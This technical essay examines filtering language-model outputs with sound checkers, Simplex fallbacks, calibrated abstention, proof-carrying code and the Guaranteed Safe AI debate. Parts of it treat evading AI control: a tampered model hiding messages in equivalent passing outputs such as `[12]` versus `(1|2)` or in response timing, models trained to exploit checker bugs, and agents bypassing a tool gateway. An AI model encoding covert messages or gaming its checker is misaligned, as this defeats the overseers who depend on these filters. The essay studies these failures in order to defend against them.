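The tests covered 60 descriptions of 20 environments. GPT-4o planned only 7 routes correctly when it solved the problems itself. Translating the problems for Dionysos gave 34 correct results, and adding the checking agent raised this to 39. The checking agent also blocked most of the remaining wrong translations, but a few got through. Halting was safe in this system because it happened at the design stage, before any robot had started to move.

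Asking a person can resolve cases that no rule covers, but it doesn't scale well. AWS warns of "approval fatigue" when human approval is the main safeguard for an agent. Someone who must approve hundreds of harmless calls a day is likely to stop reading them. Asking works better for rare decisions, such as adding a rule to *ABDA-NL*, and when the person has information the checker lacks. The system also needs a safe way to wait for the answer.

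### When doing nothing is dangerous

Refusing is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, argues that Saltzer and Schroeder could assume doing nothing was safe because they were writing about access to information. A user who cannot open a file still has all the information they had before. But when software controls a physical object, refusing a command can leave the object doing something dangerous.

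One of Massacci's examples is a heating system in Lappeenranta, Finland. An attack flooded its internet connection with traffic, and the system rebooted each time it lost the connection, until the heating shut down. After a freezing week, the only remedy was to disconnect the system by hand and reconnect it behind a firewall. Massacci also discusses the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which faulty sensors misled the anti-stall software and the pilots could not regain control.

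Giving people more control is not always safe either. Massacci imagines a satellite link that would let an experienced pilot on the ground take over an aircraft in trouble, but a terrorist might use the same link.

Digital tasks can have this problem too. Suppose an agent moves customer records by deleting them from one database and then writing them to another. If the filter allows the deletion but blocks the write, stopping then loses the records. The filter should allow the deletion only if there is a copy to restore.

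### The Simplex architecture

If stopping is dangerous, something else has to take over. Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" describes such a design, the Simplex architecture (recounted in Crenshaw 2008). It combines a simple component that its builders can trust with one that performs well but is too complex to verify.

Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs. One is fast but unverified, and the other, bubble sort, is slow but proved correct. The combined system works like this:

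1. The fast program can rearrange the items in the list but cannot add, change or delete any.
2. A timer starts, based on how fast the program is supposed to be.
3. If the program finishes in time, a verified check goes through the list once to see whether it is in order.
4. If the list is in order, the system returns it. If it isn't, or if time has run out, bubble sort does the job.

Without the restriction in step 1, a program that deleted the whole list would pass the check in step 3. The combined system always returns a correct list, whatever the fast program does. In the worst case, it takes as long as the timer, the check and bubble sort together. Sha points out that even a person could replace the fast program, and so could a language model.

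A sorting system can check whether its answer is right, but a vehicle controller often can't, because nobody can say whether a particular steering command is the correct one. Sha therefore uses a weaker test. The system predicts the vehicle's state after the command and checks whether the simple controller could still keep the vehicle stable from there. It rejects a command that might lead to instability and accepts any other. This test guards against disaster, but it can accept a clumsy or slow route as long as the simple controller could still recover.

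Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses the control laws of the older Boeing 747, which had by then been in use for more than 25 years. While the normal controller is flying, the aircraft should stay within conditions that the secondary controller can handle. Trust in the secondary controller comes largely from long experience rather than a formal proof.

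### A braking example

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and there is a stationary obstacle 45 m ahead. The backup controller does only one thing, which is to brake at 5 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is:

v² / 2a = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m

A language model proposes to hold the current speed for a while before doing anything else. The car is not going to hit anything in the next half second, so a check that looked only at the period of the command would pass both proposals below. The Simplex check instead tests whether the backup could still stop the car afterwards:

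| Candidate | Distance covered | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed for 0.5 s | 10 m | 35 m | 40 m | fail |
| Hold speed for 0.2 s | 4 m | 41 m | 40 m | pass |

The car can hold its speed for at most 0.25 s. After the 0.2 s command, 41 m remain. If the model proposes the same command again, the checker rejects it because it would leave only 37 m. If nothing else passes in time, the backup applies the brakes and the car stops 1 m short of the obstacle.

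In general, a candidate command passes only if a safe fallback remains available afterwards. Let R be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe. The system must start in R, and a command passes only if carrying it out is safe and every state it could lead to is also in R. The system is therefore still in R after each command, so the fallback remains available no matter how many commands the system carries out or how bad the model is.

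This argument depends on the numbers being right. If the check takes 0.1 s, the car travels another 2 m, so the 0.2 s command would leave 39 m and should fail. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop, so the backup was too late from the start. Sha therefore requires proof that the simple component runs on time and that faults in the complex one cannot corrupt it.

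Even stopping is safe only under certain conditions. A car stopped in a motorway lane may get hit from behind, so a better backup might have to steer onto the hard shoulder first. That would make the backup more complicated and harder to verify.

### Finding out why nothing passed

Once the fallback has dealt with the immediate situation, someone should find out why it was needed. The remedy depends on the cause:

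| Cause | Typical sign | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Weak proposer | An output written by hand passes | The model, the prompt or the number of tries |
| Contradictory commitments | A solver proves that no output can meet them all | The specification |
| Mistaken judgment | Good candidates keep failing on the same case | The user's answer to that case |
| Timeout | The verdicts are "unknown" rather than "fail" | The time limit or the way the candidate is written |

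The quickest first step is to read the verdicts and error messages. In *When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine*, Jinno describes getting an error that looked like a denial when trying to use AgentCore's policies. The message for an ordinary denial is that policy enforcement did not allow the tool call, but the message here was that policy evaluation had failed. Changing the model or the policy's conditions at random would be a poor response to such an error, because the check itself has not worked.

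Next, the developer can give the checker an output that should pass, such as a date pattern written by hand. If it passes, the specification can be met and the model is probably the problem. If it fails, the developer can see which commitment it broke and decide whether the commitment, the checker or the pattern is wrong.

A solver can check the specification for contradictions without any candidates, by testing whether any output y could satisfy φ(x, y) for the request x. AWS gives the example of a policy that allows a refund only if the customer's tier is both "Gold" and "Platinum", because its author wrote "and" instead of "or". No request can satisfy this condition, and Amazon's Cedar Analysis tool can prove that before anyone uses the policy.

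Two policies that each make sense alone can still conflict. In another of AWS's examples, one policy permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Since "forbid" overrides "permit", gold customers get no refunds at all. Trying to attach policies with such errors to a gateway fails and returns a description of the problem.

The contradiction can also be in the request. When Amazon's service for checking chatbot answers returns "impossible", the company using it may have to correct its rules. But in an example from AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*, the user claims to work both full time and part time, so they have to correct their question. If a user asks "Can they take leave?" without specifying who "they" are, the service reports an ambiguous translation, and the best response is to ask who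 the user means.

A carelessly written rule can cause contradictions that are hard to spot. AWS warns against writing `(= eligibleForParentalLeave true)` without an "if", because the solver then treats the user's eligibility as a fact, and a question from someone who says they are not eligible contradicts the policy.

Mistaken judgments are harder to find because a solver cannot tell what the user meant. With regular expressions, they don't even make the judgments impossible to satisfy. Suppose a user accepts 15-01-2026 and 16-02-2026 and rejects 31-02-2026. This pattern fits all three judgments:

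`^(15-01-2026|16-02-2026)$`

For any finite set of judgments, the same method gives a regular expression that lists the accepted strings, separated by bars, and rejects everything else. This expression fits the judgments unless the user both accepted and rejected the same string. An empty result from PICK therefore does not show that the request is impossible. In its Dates problem, for instance, the right outcome was to eliminate all four candidates, although a correct date pattern exists.

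Some requests for regular expressions are impossible to satisfy. For example, no ordinary regular expression can match exactly the strings whose brackets are correctly nested to any depth. The matching automaton has a fixed number of states, so it cannot count an unlimited number of open brackets. Establishing this takes a mathematical proof, because some regular expression will fit any finite list of judgments about which strings should match.

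### What refusals cost

An incomplete checker's needless refusals add up in long tasks. Suppose a filter refuses 5% of an agent's correct tool calls, and a task takes 20 calls. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing the task without a needless refusal is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

An attacker may also cause refusals on purpose. Saltzer and Schroeder classify blocking authorised people from using a system as a security violation, along with reading or changing information without permission. If anyone can trigger a refusal by sending a confusing request or overloading the checker, failing safe gives attackers an easy way to shut the service down.

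Whether a refusal is worth its cost depends on what is at stake. Let q be the chance that an output is wrong, B the benefit of releasing a right one and H the harm from releasing a wrong one. If withholding costs nothing beyond the lost benefit, releasing the output is better on average when:

(1 − q)B > qH

If the harm of a wrong output is four times the benefit of a correct one, the system should withhold any output with more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the limit is 1%. When doing nothing is itself harmful, as with the heating in Lappeenranta, the calculation has to include that harm too.

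Refusals also create pressure to loosen the check. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred mistaken refusals because people notice them quickly, but this also means that almost all complaints are about refusals. Every wrongly refused refund annoys someone, while a wrongly approved one may go unnoticed for months. A team that adjusts its policies only in response to complaints will probably loosen them over time.

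A change can loosen a policy even when it makes the policy look stricter. In one of AWS's examples, a policy permits bulk discounts for orders of at least 50 items unless the order contains limited-edition products. Someone then changes the exception to apply only if the order also has more than 200 items. The new policy is longer and looks stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, which the gateway would previously have denied. Cedar Analysis compares the two versions and reports that the new one is more permissive, but a person still has to decide whether the company wants that.

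### Withholding at a chosen error rate

Many tasks have no sound checker, so releasing any output carries some risk. In selective prediction, the system manages that risk by scoring how reliable each output seems, releasing it if the score is good enough and otherwise abstaining. The system's coverage is the share of requests that get an output.

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) scores answers through a debate in which one model defends an answer and another challenges it. The answer counts as reliable if the challenger accepts it and the defender never changed its answer. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 defending and Claude Haiku 4.5 challenging, 77% of answers met this condition, and 84.2% of those were right. But on the harder Humanity's Last Exam, with weaker pairs of models, accepted answers were sometimes no more accurate than rejected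 ones, or even less accurate. When an answer doesn't meet the condition, a user can withhold it or take a majority vote over several attempts. The majority vote does not fail safe, because it keeps coverage at 100% by always returning an answer.

*SCP-NL2TL*, from August 2026, adds a mathematical bound on the error rate. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, apply it to the translation of English instructions into temporal logic. A robot might carry out a wrong formula perfectly, so the system should withhold translations that are likely to be wrong. It works in four steps:

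1. A language model translates the instruction into a formula.
2. A second model translates the formula back into English, and a third compares the result with the instruction. The system also has the first model translate the instruction five times and measures how many of the formulas agree. The average of the two results is a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means a less reliable translation.
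3. Before deployment, the developers run the system on examples with known correct formulas and set a threshold for the score.
4. In use, the system releases a formula only if its score is at or below the threshold.

In one case, the instruction was for two objects to overlap throughout some period of 10 time units starting between times 12 and 17. The model's formula instead required overlap from 20 to 30 units after the start. Translating the formula back into English exposed the difference. Comparing the translation with the instruction gave a score of 0.375, and the system withheld the formula.

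The threshold depends on a risk budget α, the largest acceptable chance that a request leads to the release of a wrong formula. With n calibration examples, the developers choose the highest threshold for which:

(wrong formulas accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

For n = 200 and α = 0.10, the system may accept at most 19 wrong formulas from the calibration set. The extra 1 accounts for the next request, whose outcome is unknown. If that request comes from the same source as the calibration examples, the chance of releasing a wrong formula is at most 10%, averaged over possible calibration sets. For a particular set, the chance can be somewhat higher. If no threshold meets the condition, the system abstains on every request.

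Wang and colleagues tested three languages: LTL; signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time limits and continuous measurements; and SpaTiaL, which describes how objects are positioned over time. These are the results with a budget of 10%:

| Task | Wrong formulas without abstention | Requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| STL, all difficulty levels together | 48% | 34.7% |
| SpaTiaL, all levels together | about 15% | 88.9% |
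| SpaTiaL, hardest level | 30.9% | about 77% |
| LTL, all levels together | 50% to 65%, depending on the level | none |

On the hardest SpaTiaL level, abstaining on about 23% of requests reduced the share for which the system released a wrong formula from 30.9% to 8.8%, so almost all the withheld formulas must have been wrong. On STL, the score was much less accurate. If wrong releases reached the allowed limit, the system withheld about half of the correct formulas.

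The budget counts wrong releases as a share of all requests, including those that got no answer, but a user who receives a formula wants to know how likely that formula is to be wrong. On STL, where only 34.7 of every 100 requests were accepted, 10 wrong releases per 100 requests would mean that about 29% of the released formulas were wrong. By the earlier inequality, releasing them would make sense only if the harm from a wrong formula was less than about two and a half times the benefit of a right one. On the hardest SpaTiaL level, about 11% of the released formulas were wrong.

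The bound also depends on new requests resembling the calibration examples. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues set the STL threshold at one difficulty level and tested it at another, again with an error budget of 10%. The error rate exceeded the budget in four of the six combinations and reached 15.1% in one. They then added a screen that rejects instructions unlike those in the calibration data. This brought three of the four error rates back under 10%, but the fourth stayed at 15.1%.

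In that experiment, two of the three levels went over budget even when the difficulty stayed the same, at 12.5% and 13.7% before screening. All three had averaged less than 10% in the main test. Developers who rely on such a threshold should therefore keep measuring the error rate on their own requests after deployment.

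## How filtering relates to formal verification

A filter with a sound checker never releases an output that violates the specification, whatever the request. This guarantee is close to what formal verification offers, although the language model itself is unverified. By contrast, the risk budget in *SCP-NL2TL* only limits how often the system releases wrong formulas, and only for requests like those in the calibration set.

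Two claims are easy to confuse here:

- About the model: for every request x and every output y that the model could produce for x, φ(x, y) holds.
- About one output: for this request x and this output y, φ(x, y) holds.

If developers could prove that a model's outputs always meet the specification, they would not need a filter. But this claim is usually false. GPT-5 returned a date pattern that accepts 31-02-2026, so no method can prove that it never returns such a pattern. Even a true claim would be very hard to prove. Researchers can prove limits on the behaviour of small neural networks, but Steve Omohundro, a long-standing advocate of formal methods, doubts that this is practical for the networks behind language models. He wrote this in a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), and Ammann, who also defends formal methods, largely agrees.

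Proving the claim about one output doesn't require analyzing the network, because the checker examines the pattern regardless of where it came from.

### The guarantee and its proof

Assume two things about the filtered system:

1. Soundness: if checker(x, y) = pass, then φ(x, y) holds.
2. No bypass: for each request x, the system returns either ⊥ or an output y for which checker(x, y) = pass.

Then, for every request x, the system returns either ⊥ or an output y for which φ(x, y) holds.

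We prove this for an arbitrary request x. If the system returns ⊥, there is nothing to show. Otherwise it returns some output y. Because there is no bypass, checker(x, y) = pass, and because the checker is sound, φ(x, y) holds.

The proof does not refer to the model, so the result holds for any model, including later versions and ones that have been tampered with. Like formal verification of the model, the result covers every request, but it applies to the whole system and allows the system to return ⊥. Developers who want a machine-checked proof have to verify the checker and the release code, which are ordinary programs that can stay the same when the model changes.

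Both assumptions are stronger than they look. Soundness has to hold for every possible candidate, including one that exploits a bug in the checker, and a system that draws thousands of candidates might produce one that does. The risk is greater if developers train a model against the checker, because training rewards anything that passes. David Dalrymple, interviewed in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), expects this to be much less of a problem with a proof checker than with tests, since a proof has to cover all cases.

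"No bypass" means the model can affect the world only through released outputs. An agent that can reach some tools without the gateway breaks this assumption. The system also needs limits on attempts and time, because the proof covers only requests that get a response.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A system that returns ⊥ to every request satisfies the guarantee, so the guarantee does not make a system useful.

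The guarantee also holds whatever the model's aims are, so it provides no evidence about them. If several outputs would pass, the model determines which one the user gets. A model that someone has tampered with could use these choices to send hidden messages. For example, a date pattern can contain either `[12]` or `(1|2)`, which match the same characters, and a series of such choices could spell out a message while every pattern passes.

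Ammann addresses this by requiring a proof that the output is the only acceptable one. The model can then convey at most one bit per request, because the system returns either that output or ⊥. Eight acceptable outputs would allow nine possible results, including ⊥, or about 3.2 bits. For date patterns, a program could rewrite every pattern that passes the filter in one standard form, but letters and essays have no standard form. The bits also add up over many requests, and a reader of Ammann's post pointed out that response times could carry information too.

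Finally, the guarantee covers only what is specified in φ. This limitation is older than language models and is clear in the methods that filtering derives from.

### Proof-carrying code

An operating system's kernel is the core program that controls the computer, and a mistake in code that runs inside it can bring everything down. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, let a kernel accept machine code from strangers, provided that the code came with a proof of its safety. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), describes the general method:

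1. The recipient publishes a safety policy. It lists the permitted operations, the conditions for each, and what must be true when the code starts and when it ends.
2. The author writes the code and a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The recipient computes a logical formula from the code and the policy. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy.
4. The recipient checks that the author's proof really proves this formula, and then runs the code as often as needed without further checks.

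Because the recipient computes the formula from the code that arrived, the author cannot substitute a valid proof about a different program. If somebody alters the code in transit, the proof will usually fail the check, but if it passes, the altered code is safe too. A digital signature would only identify the author, who may have made a mistake.

Necula's example is a short program in hand-optimised machine code that adds up the numbers in a list. The policy requires the program to read only the memory it is allowed to read and to return a whole number if it finishes, but it doesn't require that number to be the sum. A program that always returned 0 would pass, and so would one that looped forever without touching any memory. This may be acceptable to the recipient, since the policy was meant to protect the system, not to ensure correct sums.

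### Translation validation and certifying algorithms

A compiler translates programs into a language closer to the machine's. Proving that a compiler always translates correctly is very hard, and even a small change to the compiler means redoing the proof. *Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) proposed checking each translation instead. An analyser compares the original program with its translation. If they match, the analyser writes a proof, which a very simple proof checker then examines. Otherwise, the analyser produces a case in which the two behave differently.

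They applied this to a compiler that turns programs in SIGNAL, a language for control systems, into C. One SIGNAL program reads a number, counts down to 1 and then reads the next number. The C version needs several instructions for each step of the countdown, and its variables are out of date in between. They therefore compared the two programs at only one point in each round of the C program's loop, where the variables should agree.

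The compiler supplies no proof, unlike the author in proof-carrying code, so the analyser has to find one itself. The same arrangement works if a language model does the translating. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) lists among its applications the translation of C programs into Rust by a language model, with a proof that the old and new programs are equivalent. Language models change even more often than compilers, so there is more reason to check the output instead of verifying the model itself.

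A certifying algorithm makes checking easier by returning each answer with a witness, which is extra information that shows the answer is right. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) describes a user who inputs x, receives the answer y and the witness w, and checks all three together.

Take the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, which is 18. A user can easily see that 18 divides both numbers, but not that no larger number does. An extended version of Euclid's ancient method also returns the numbers 4 and −5, because:

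4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left side, so it divides 18 and cannot be larger than 18. The user has checked the answer without knowing how the program found it.

Mehlhorn, in *Certifying Algorithms*, gives an example with a witness for "no". The problem is to decide whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The witness is such a colouring if the answer is "yes", and a closed loop with an odd number of points if it is "no", since colours cannot alternate all the way around such a loop. Without the loop, a user who received a "no" would have to trust it or solve the problem again. Mehlhorn and his colleague Näher built a large software library on this principle from 1995.

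### Proof-carrying code completions

Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024), in *Vision Paper*, treat a language model as Necula's untrusted author. Most programmers cannot write a formal specification for every request, so the user instead chooses from a list of safety rules, such as "no file path contains `..`", and can reuse the chosen rules for every later request. The system attaches these rules as preconditions to the few functions that can do damage, such as those that open or write files. The model then writes code in Dafny, and Dafny's verifier accepts a call to one of these functions only if it can prove the preconditions. If verification fails, the system sends the error messages back to the model, for up to five attempts.

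In the paper's one test case, GPT-4 had to write code that adds a file name to the path `/home/user/documents/`. Its ordinary Python version would accept `../../etc/passwd`, in which each `..` means "go up one folder", and so could expose a file outside the user's documents. With the safety rules in place, GPT-4 wrote a Dafny version that passed on the first attempt.

That version had its own preconditions, written by GPT-4, which exclude dangerous file names. The proof therefore applies only if the rest of the program checks each name before passing it on. Kamran and colleagues also made sure that these preconditions did not contradict one another. No call can meet contradictory preconditions, so Dafny would accept any claim about what the code does when called.

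The choice of rules matters as much here as in Necula's example. In 2023, the programming assistant GitHub Copilot completed a function that was meant to fetch a user's public encryption key. Its code returned the private key instead, which nobody else should see. The path to that key contains no `..`, so the rule about paths would not have blocked this code. The system also offers a rule against access to sensitive files, but a user would have had to select it.

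### When the output is a program

If the output is a number, the checker has to judge one value. If the output is a program, φ(x, y) is usually a statement about everything the program could do:

for every input z that meets the precondition, y(z) meets the postcondition

When a model's output is a program, checking that output means formally verifying the program for all its inputs, as Dafny did for the method that returns the largest element of a list. In this case, filtering is formal verification applied to a program that a model wrote.

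Developers can avoid this by checking each result when the program runs, as Sha's sorting system does. That is often easier, but the check takes time on every run, and an empty result can come at an inconvenient time. If the checker verifies the program in advance, an empty result comes while somebody can still write the program another way.

No checker can verify every correct program, because the halting problem is undecidable, as Turing proved. In a reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro argues that this is not a serious obstacle because engineers can design programs that can be proved correct.

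Verified programs have stood up well to attack. In a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, security testers spent a long time trying to break into systems with verified components, including a piloted helicopter. They could not break the verified components. The difficulty was that the effort of writing proofs grew quickly with the size of the program.

### What a step-by-step monitor can enforce

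A gateway such as AgentCore's checks each of an agent's tool calls as it arrives, with no information about later calls. Fred Schneider's paper "Enforceable Security Policies" (2000) analyzes execution monitors, which work under the same constraint. They watch a running system one step at a time and stop it before a step that would break a rule. Schneider proved that they can enforce only safety properties.

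Leslie Lamport describes a safety property as a requirement that some bad thing never happens, and Kamran and colleagues use the same description. Any violation occurs at a definite step, and nothing that follows can make up for it. An example is "Never delete a customer's record without a backup."

The limit exists because a monitor has access only to the steps so far. It should stop the system only if those steps leave no acceptable way to continue, so it can enforce a rule only if every violation shows up after a finite number of steps. The formula G(r → F(b)) from the study of lights does not meet this condition. Even if red came on a thousand steps ago and blue has been off ever since, blue could still come on at the next step, so the monitor can never declare a violation.

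If the specification adds a deadline, such as requiring the blue light to come on within ten steps of the red, the monitor can detect when time has run out. Stopping the system would not turn the blue light on, so a fallback would have to do that. A monitor still cannot enforce some safety properties, for example because it cannot observe the relevant actions or cannot prevent them.

Schneider's limit does not apply to a filter that has the whole plan before anything runs. A model checker can check every path through a robot's plan and prove that the robot eventually reaches its target, which no step-by-step monitor can do. This is a good reason to have an agent submit a complete plan when the task allows it.

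### Requirements on sets of outputs

Some requirements concern how outputs compare with each other. Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide on loans, and two applicants who differ only in ethnicity must get the same decision. Anna and Bella are two such applicants:

| Decision for Anna | Decision for Bella | Equal treatment? |
|---|---|---|
| approve | approve | yes |
| refuse | refuse | yes |
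| approve | refuse | no |
| refuse | approve | no |

A checker given only Anna's result cannot determine whether the treatment was equal, because a refusal appears in both an acceptable row and an unacceptable one, and so does an approval. Clarkson and Schneider later named such requirements hyperproperties.

A filter can enforce equal treatment only by changing what it checks. There are a few ways to do that:

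- Impose a stricter commitment, such as approving exactly those applicants whose income is at least three times the yearly repayment. Everyone with the same income and repayment then gets the same decision, but the bank has had to settle the rule itself.
- Keep a record of earlier decisions and reject any that conflicts with them. If Anna was refused by mistake, this forces the same mistake on Bella.
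- Have the model write a program that makes the decisions, and verify the program. The checker can then consider all pairs of applicants who differ only in ethnicity and prove that the program treats them alike.

With a verified program, a requirement on many outputs of the program becomes a requirement on one output of the model.

Empty results also need attention, because one group of users can get worse service even when every released answer meets the specification. For example, a filter might pass every correct answer to questions in standard English but often return ⊥ for questions in a dialect. Hidden messages are a similar problem, because a single output does not show what the system would have returned in other circumstances.

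### Commitments about effects in the world

The date pattern, the sum and the loan decision are all outputs that a checker can examine directly. A commitment such as "nobody gets hurt" concerns what happens afterwards. To check it, the checker needs a world model, which is a description of what could happen as a result of an output. If W(x, y) is the set of outcomes that the world model allows after output y, the specification becomes:

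φ(x, y): every outcome in W(x, y) is acceptable

The robot's two-state surroundings and the car's stopping-distance formula were small world models. The proof of the guarantee still works, but it now covers only the outcomes in W. The guarantee holds in the real world only if the actual outcome is in W.

Dalrymple and colleagues made this the basis of a general proposal called Guaranteed Safe AI. It combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee that the AI system, or its output, meets the specification according to the world model. A filter is therefore one way to carry out the proposal. Omohundro, a co-author, uses the word "gatekeeper" for a program that checks the AI's proofs before letting its solutions take effect. The proposal uses "safety" broadly, so a safety specification can include more than Schneider's safety properties.

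The researchers rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, only assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every situation |
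| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: an automatic search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proven limit on the chance of failure, with a proof that people can read |

Most of the filters in the preceding sections use level 3 specifications. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 8 means testing with a known bound on how much remains uncovered, and level 9 is like level 10 without the readable proof.

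The case against relying on tests is that conditions can change after testing. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without help, it is reasonable to expect few failures on similar roads. But human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, and the test results would then no longer apply. The same change could invalidate a world model, but there the assumption about drivers is written down, so people can examine it and watch for signs that it no longer holds.

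An unreliable world model weakens the guarantee in a way that one can calculate. Suppose the model is wrong with a chance of at most ε at each step. A plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is then safe in reality with a chance of at least:

(1 − ε)^n

With ε = 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000 steps. A proof relative to a slightly unreliable model therefore gives much stronger assurance over a short period than over a long one.

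### Dickson's objections and the replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that formal guarantees will not be available soon for the dangers that matter most. Proofs are about symbols, and nobody has a complete set of rules for the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal methods to show that its software was free of certain internal faults. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the software. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk in a Mars mission.

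Ammann accepts that every guarantee is relative to a model but denies that the model has to be exact. The model can leave many things open, as long as the truth is among the possibilities it allows. In the braking example, a builder who does not know the road's condition could assume the car brakes at anything from 4 to 8 m/s². The checker then has to allow for the weakest braking, which is too cautious on a dry road, but the guarantee also holds on a wet one. The same approach answers part of Dickson's objection that nobody can measure the starting conditions precisely enough, because the checker needs only limits on those conditions, not exact values.

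A more cautious model leads to more empty results, because no plan will pass if the model allows too many possibilities. Ammann's argument works well where engineers know reasonable limits for everything that matters, as they do for brakes. It is much less convincing for human behaviour, where a cautious model would have to allow almost anything.

The sharpest dispute is over machines that make DNA to order, which could help someone produce a dangerous virus. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a system that would judge whether the risk from any given sequence stays below a limit. Dickson objects that predicting the harm from a new sequence would require simulating a human body for years. By comparison, in 2022 a leading research group simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes. One reader replied that the proposal was only about machines that cannot make certain known pathogens, but it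 includes the risk-judging system as well and lists those machines among the easier tasks.

The defenders suggest two ways to avoid the simulation. Ammann would test whether any protein made by a virus can help it enter a human cell, by modelling how the viral proteins interact with each protein on the cell's surface. If none can, the virus cannot infect people. The test would wrongly block some useful gene therapies, and it would not cover Dickson's other example, in which someone inserts a harmful sequence directly into human cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds also describes such modelling as wildly beyond the state of the art.

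Omohundro would instead have a safety board keep a list of approved sequences and prove that the machine makes nothing else. This is the more practical suggestion because it removes biology from the specification. The checker only has to compare a sequence with a list, and the board makes the difficult judgment. A researcher with a new and harmless sequence would have to wait for approval.

Software raises a related problem, even though its rules are known exactly. A reader of Dickson's post pointed out that we can prove a program does what its specification requires, but we can hardly prove that it will never trigger an unknown bug in some database server elsewhere on the internet. Such a proof would need a description of every system the program might reach. A cautious specification could forbid the program from contacting anything outside an approved list, but this would again make it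 somewhat less useful.

Dickson also objects that advocates promise a failure rate of zero, but the definition given by Dalrymple and colleagues allows a proven upper limit on the chance of failure. Ammann's example is a guarantee that a component has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C. Such a guarantee is only as reliable as the probabilities in the world model, however, and Dickson's doubts about those probabilities still apply.

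Both Ammann and Dalrymple's group want to monitor the system after deployment and switch to a backup if the observations stop matching the world model. The proof shows that the system is safe if the world model is right, and the monitor tests whether it is right. Monitoring helps only if the mismatch shows up before the harm is done. A critic who had attended the workshop where the proposal took shape replied that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This objection overlooks the proof's dependence on the world model, but it is a fair criticism of the name, since "guaranteed safe" suggests something unconditional.

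Dickson's last objection is that buyers cannot tell whether a proof applies to the machine in front of them. Its circuits might differ from those in the proof, and buyers of an internet service have no machine to inspect. Ammann proposes cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, and hardware that resists tampering. Both add parts that have to work, much as the release path does in a filter.

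By the end of the exchange, the two sides are closer than the titles of their pieces suggest. Ammann recommends the approach for systems such as electricity grids and supply chains, but considers it unsuitable for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended. Dickson supports using formal methods to find faults in software. They still disagree about how far the approach can extend into the physical world, and how soon.

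### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest test of these ideas named in the debate is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and runs until the end of 2027. The original plan was to apply AI to physical systems with quantitative safety guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

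Much of that plan has changed. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a funding round for teams that would have trained specialised AI systems to write the models and proofs. Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably learn the necessary skills anyway. According to Ammann's updated programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the £18 million set aside for this work went to software tools for modelling and verification. Ammann has since become the programme's director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser.

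ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had been meant to show a safer way to deploy powerful AI than offering it to everyone as a general chat service. This plan assumed that developers might hold back high-risk models, but they had not. Ammann's thesis adds that international agreement on gatekeepers is now less likely in time.

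The new direction avoids most of Dickson's objections, because code determines what software does far more closely than DNA determines what a virus does. It also means the programme will provide less evidence on whether the approach works for physical systems, although the first round of projects in that area is continuing. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and is building mathematical models of the processes they described. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

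Most recently, ARIA has committed £22 million to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in everyday use. Their subjects range from code on millions of Android devices to systems for containing AI agents.

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs sooner than with world models and specifications, and the programme's priorities now reflect this. Ammann argues that automating the proofs leaves people to understand and audit the specifications and the assumptions behind them. The programme therefore also funds tools that look for surprising cases, hidden assumptions and counterexamples, so people can find mistakes in a specification before a system relies on it.

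## Outputs that pass the check and are still wrong

A filter can have a sound checker that nothing bypasses and still release useless outputs, because its specification is too loose. Lahiri gives an example in which GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for a method that finds the elements two lists have in common. Slightly simplified, its postconditions are:

```
ensures forall x :: x in result ==> x in a && x in b
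ensures forall p, q :: 0 <= p < q < |result| ==> result[p] != result[q]
```

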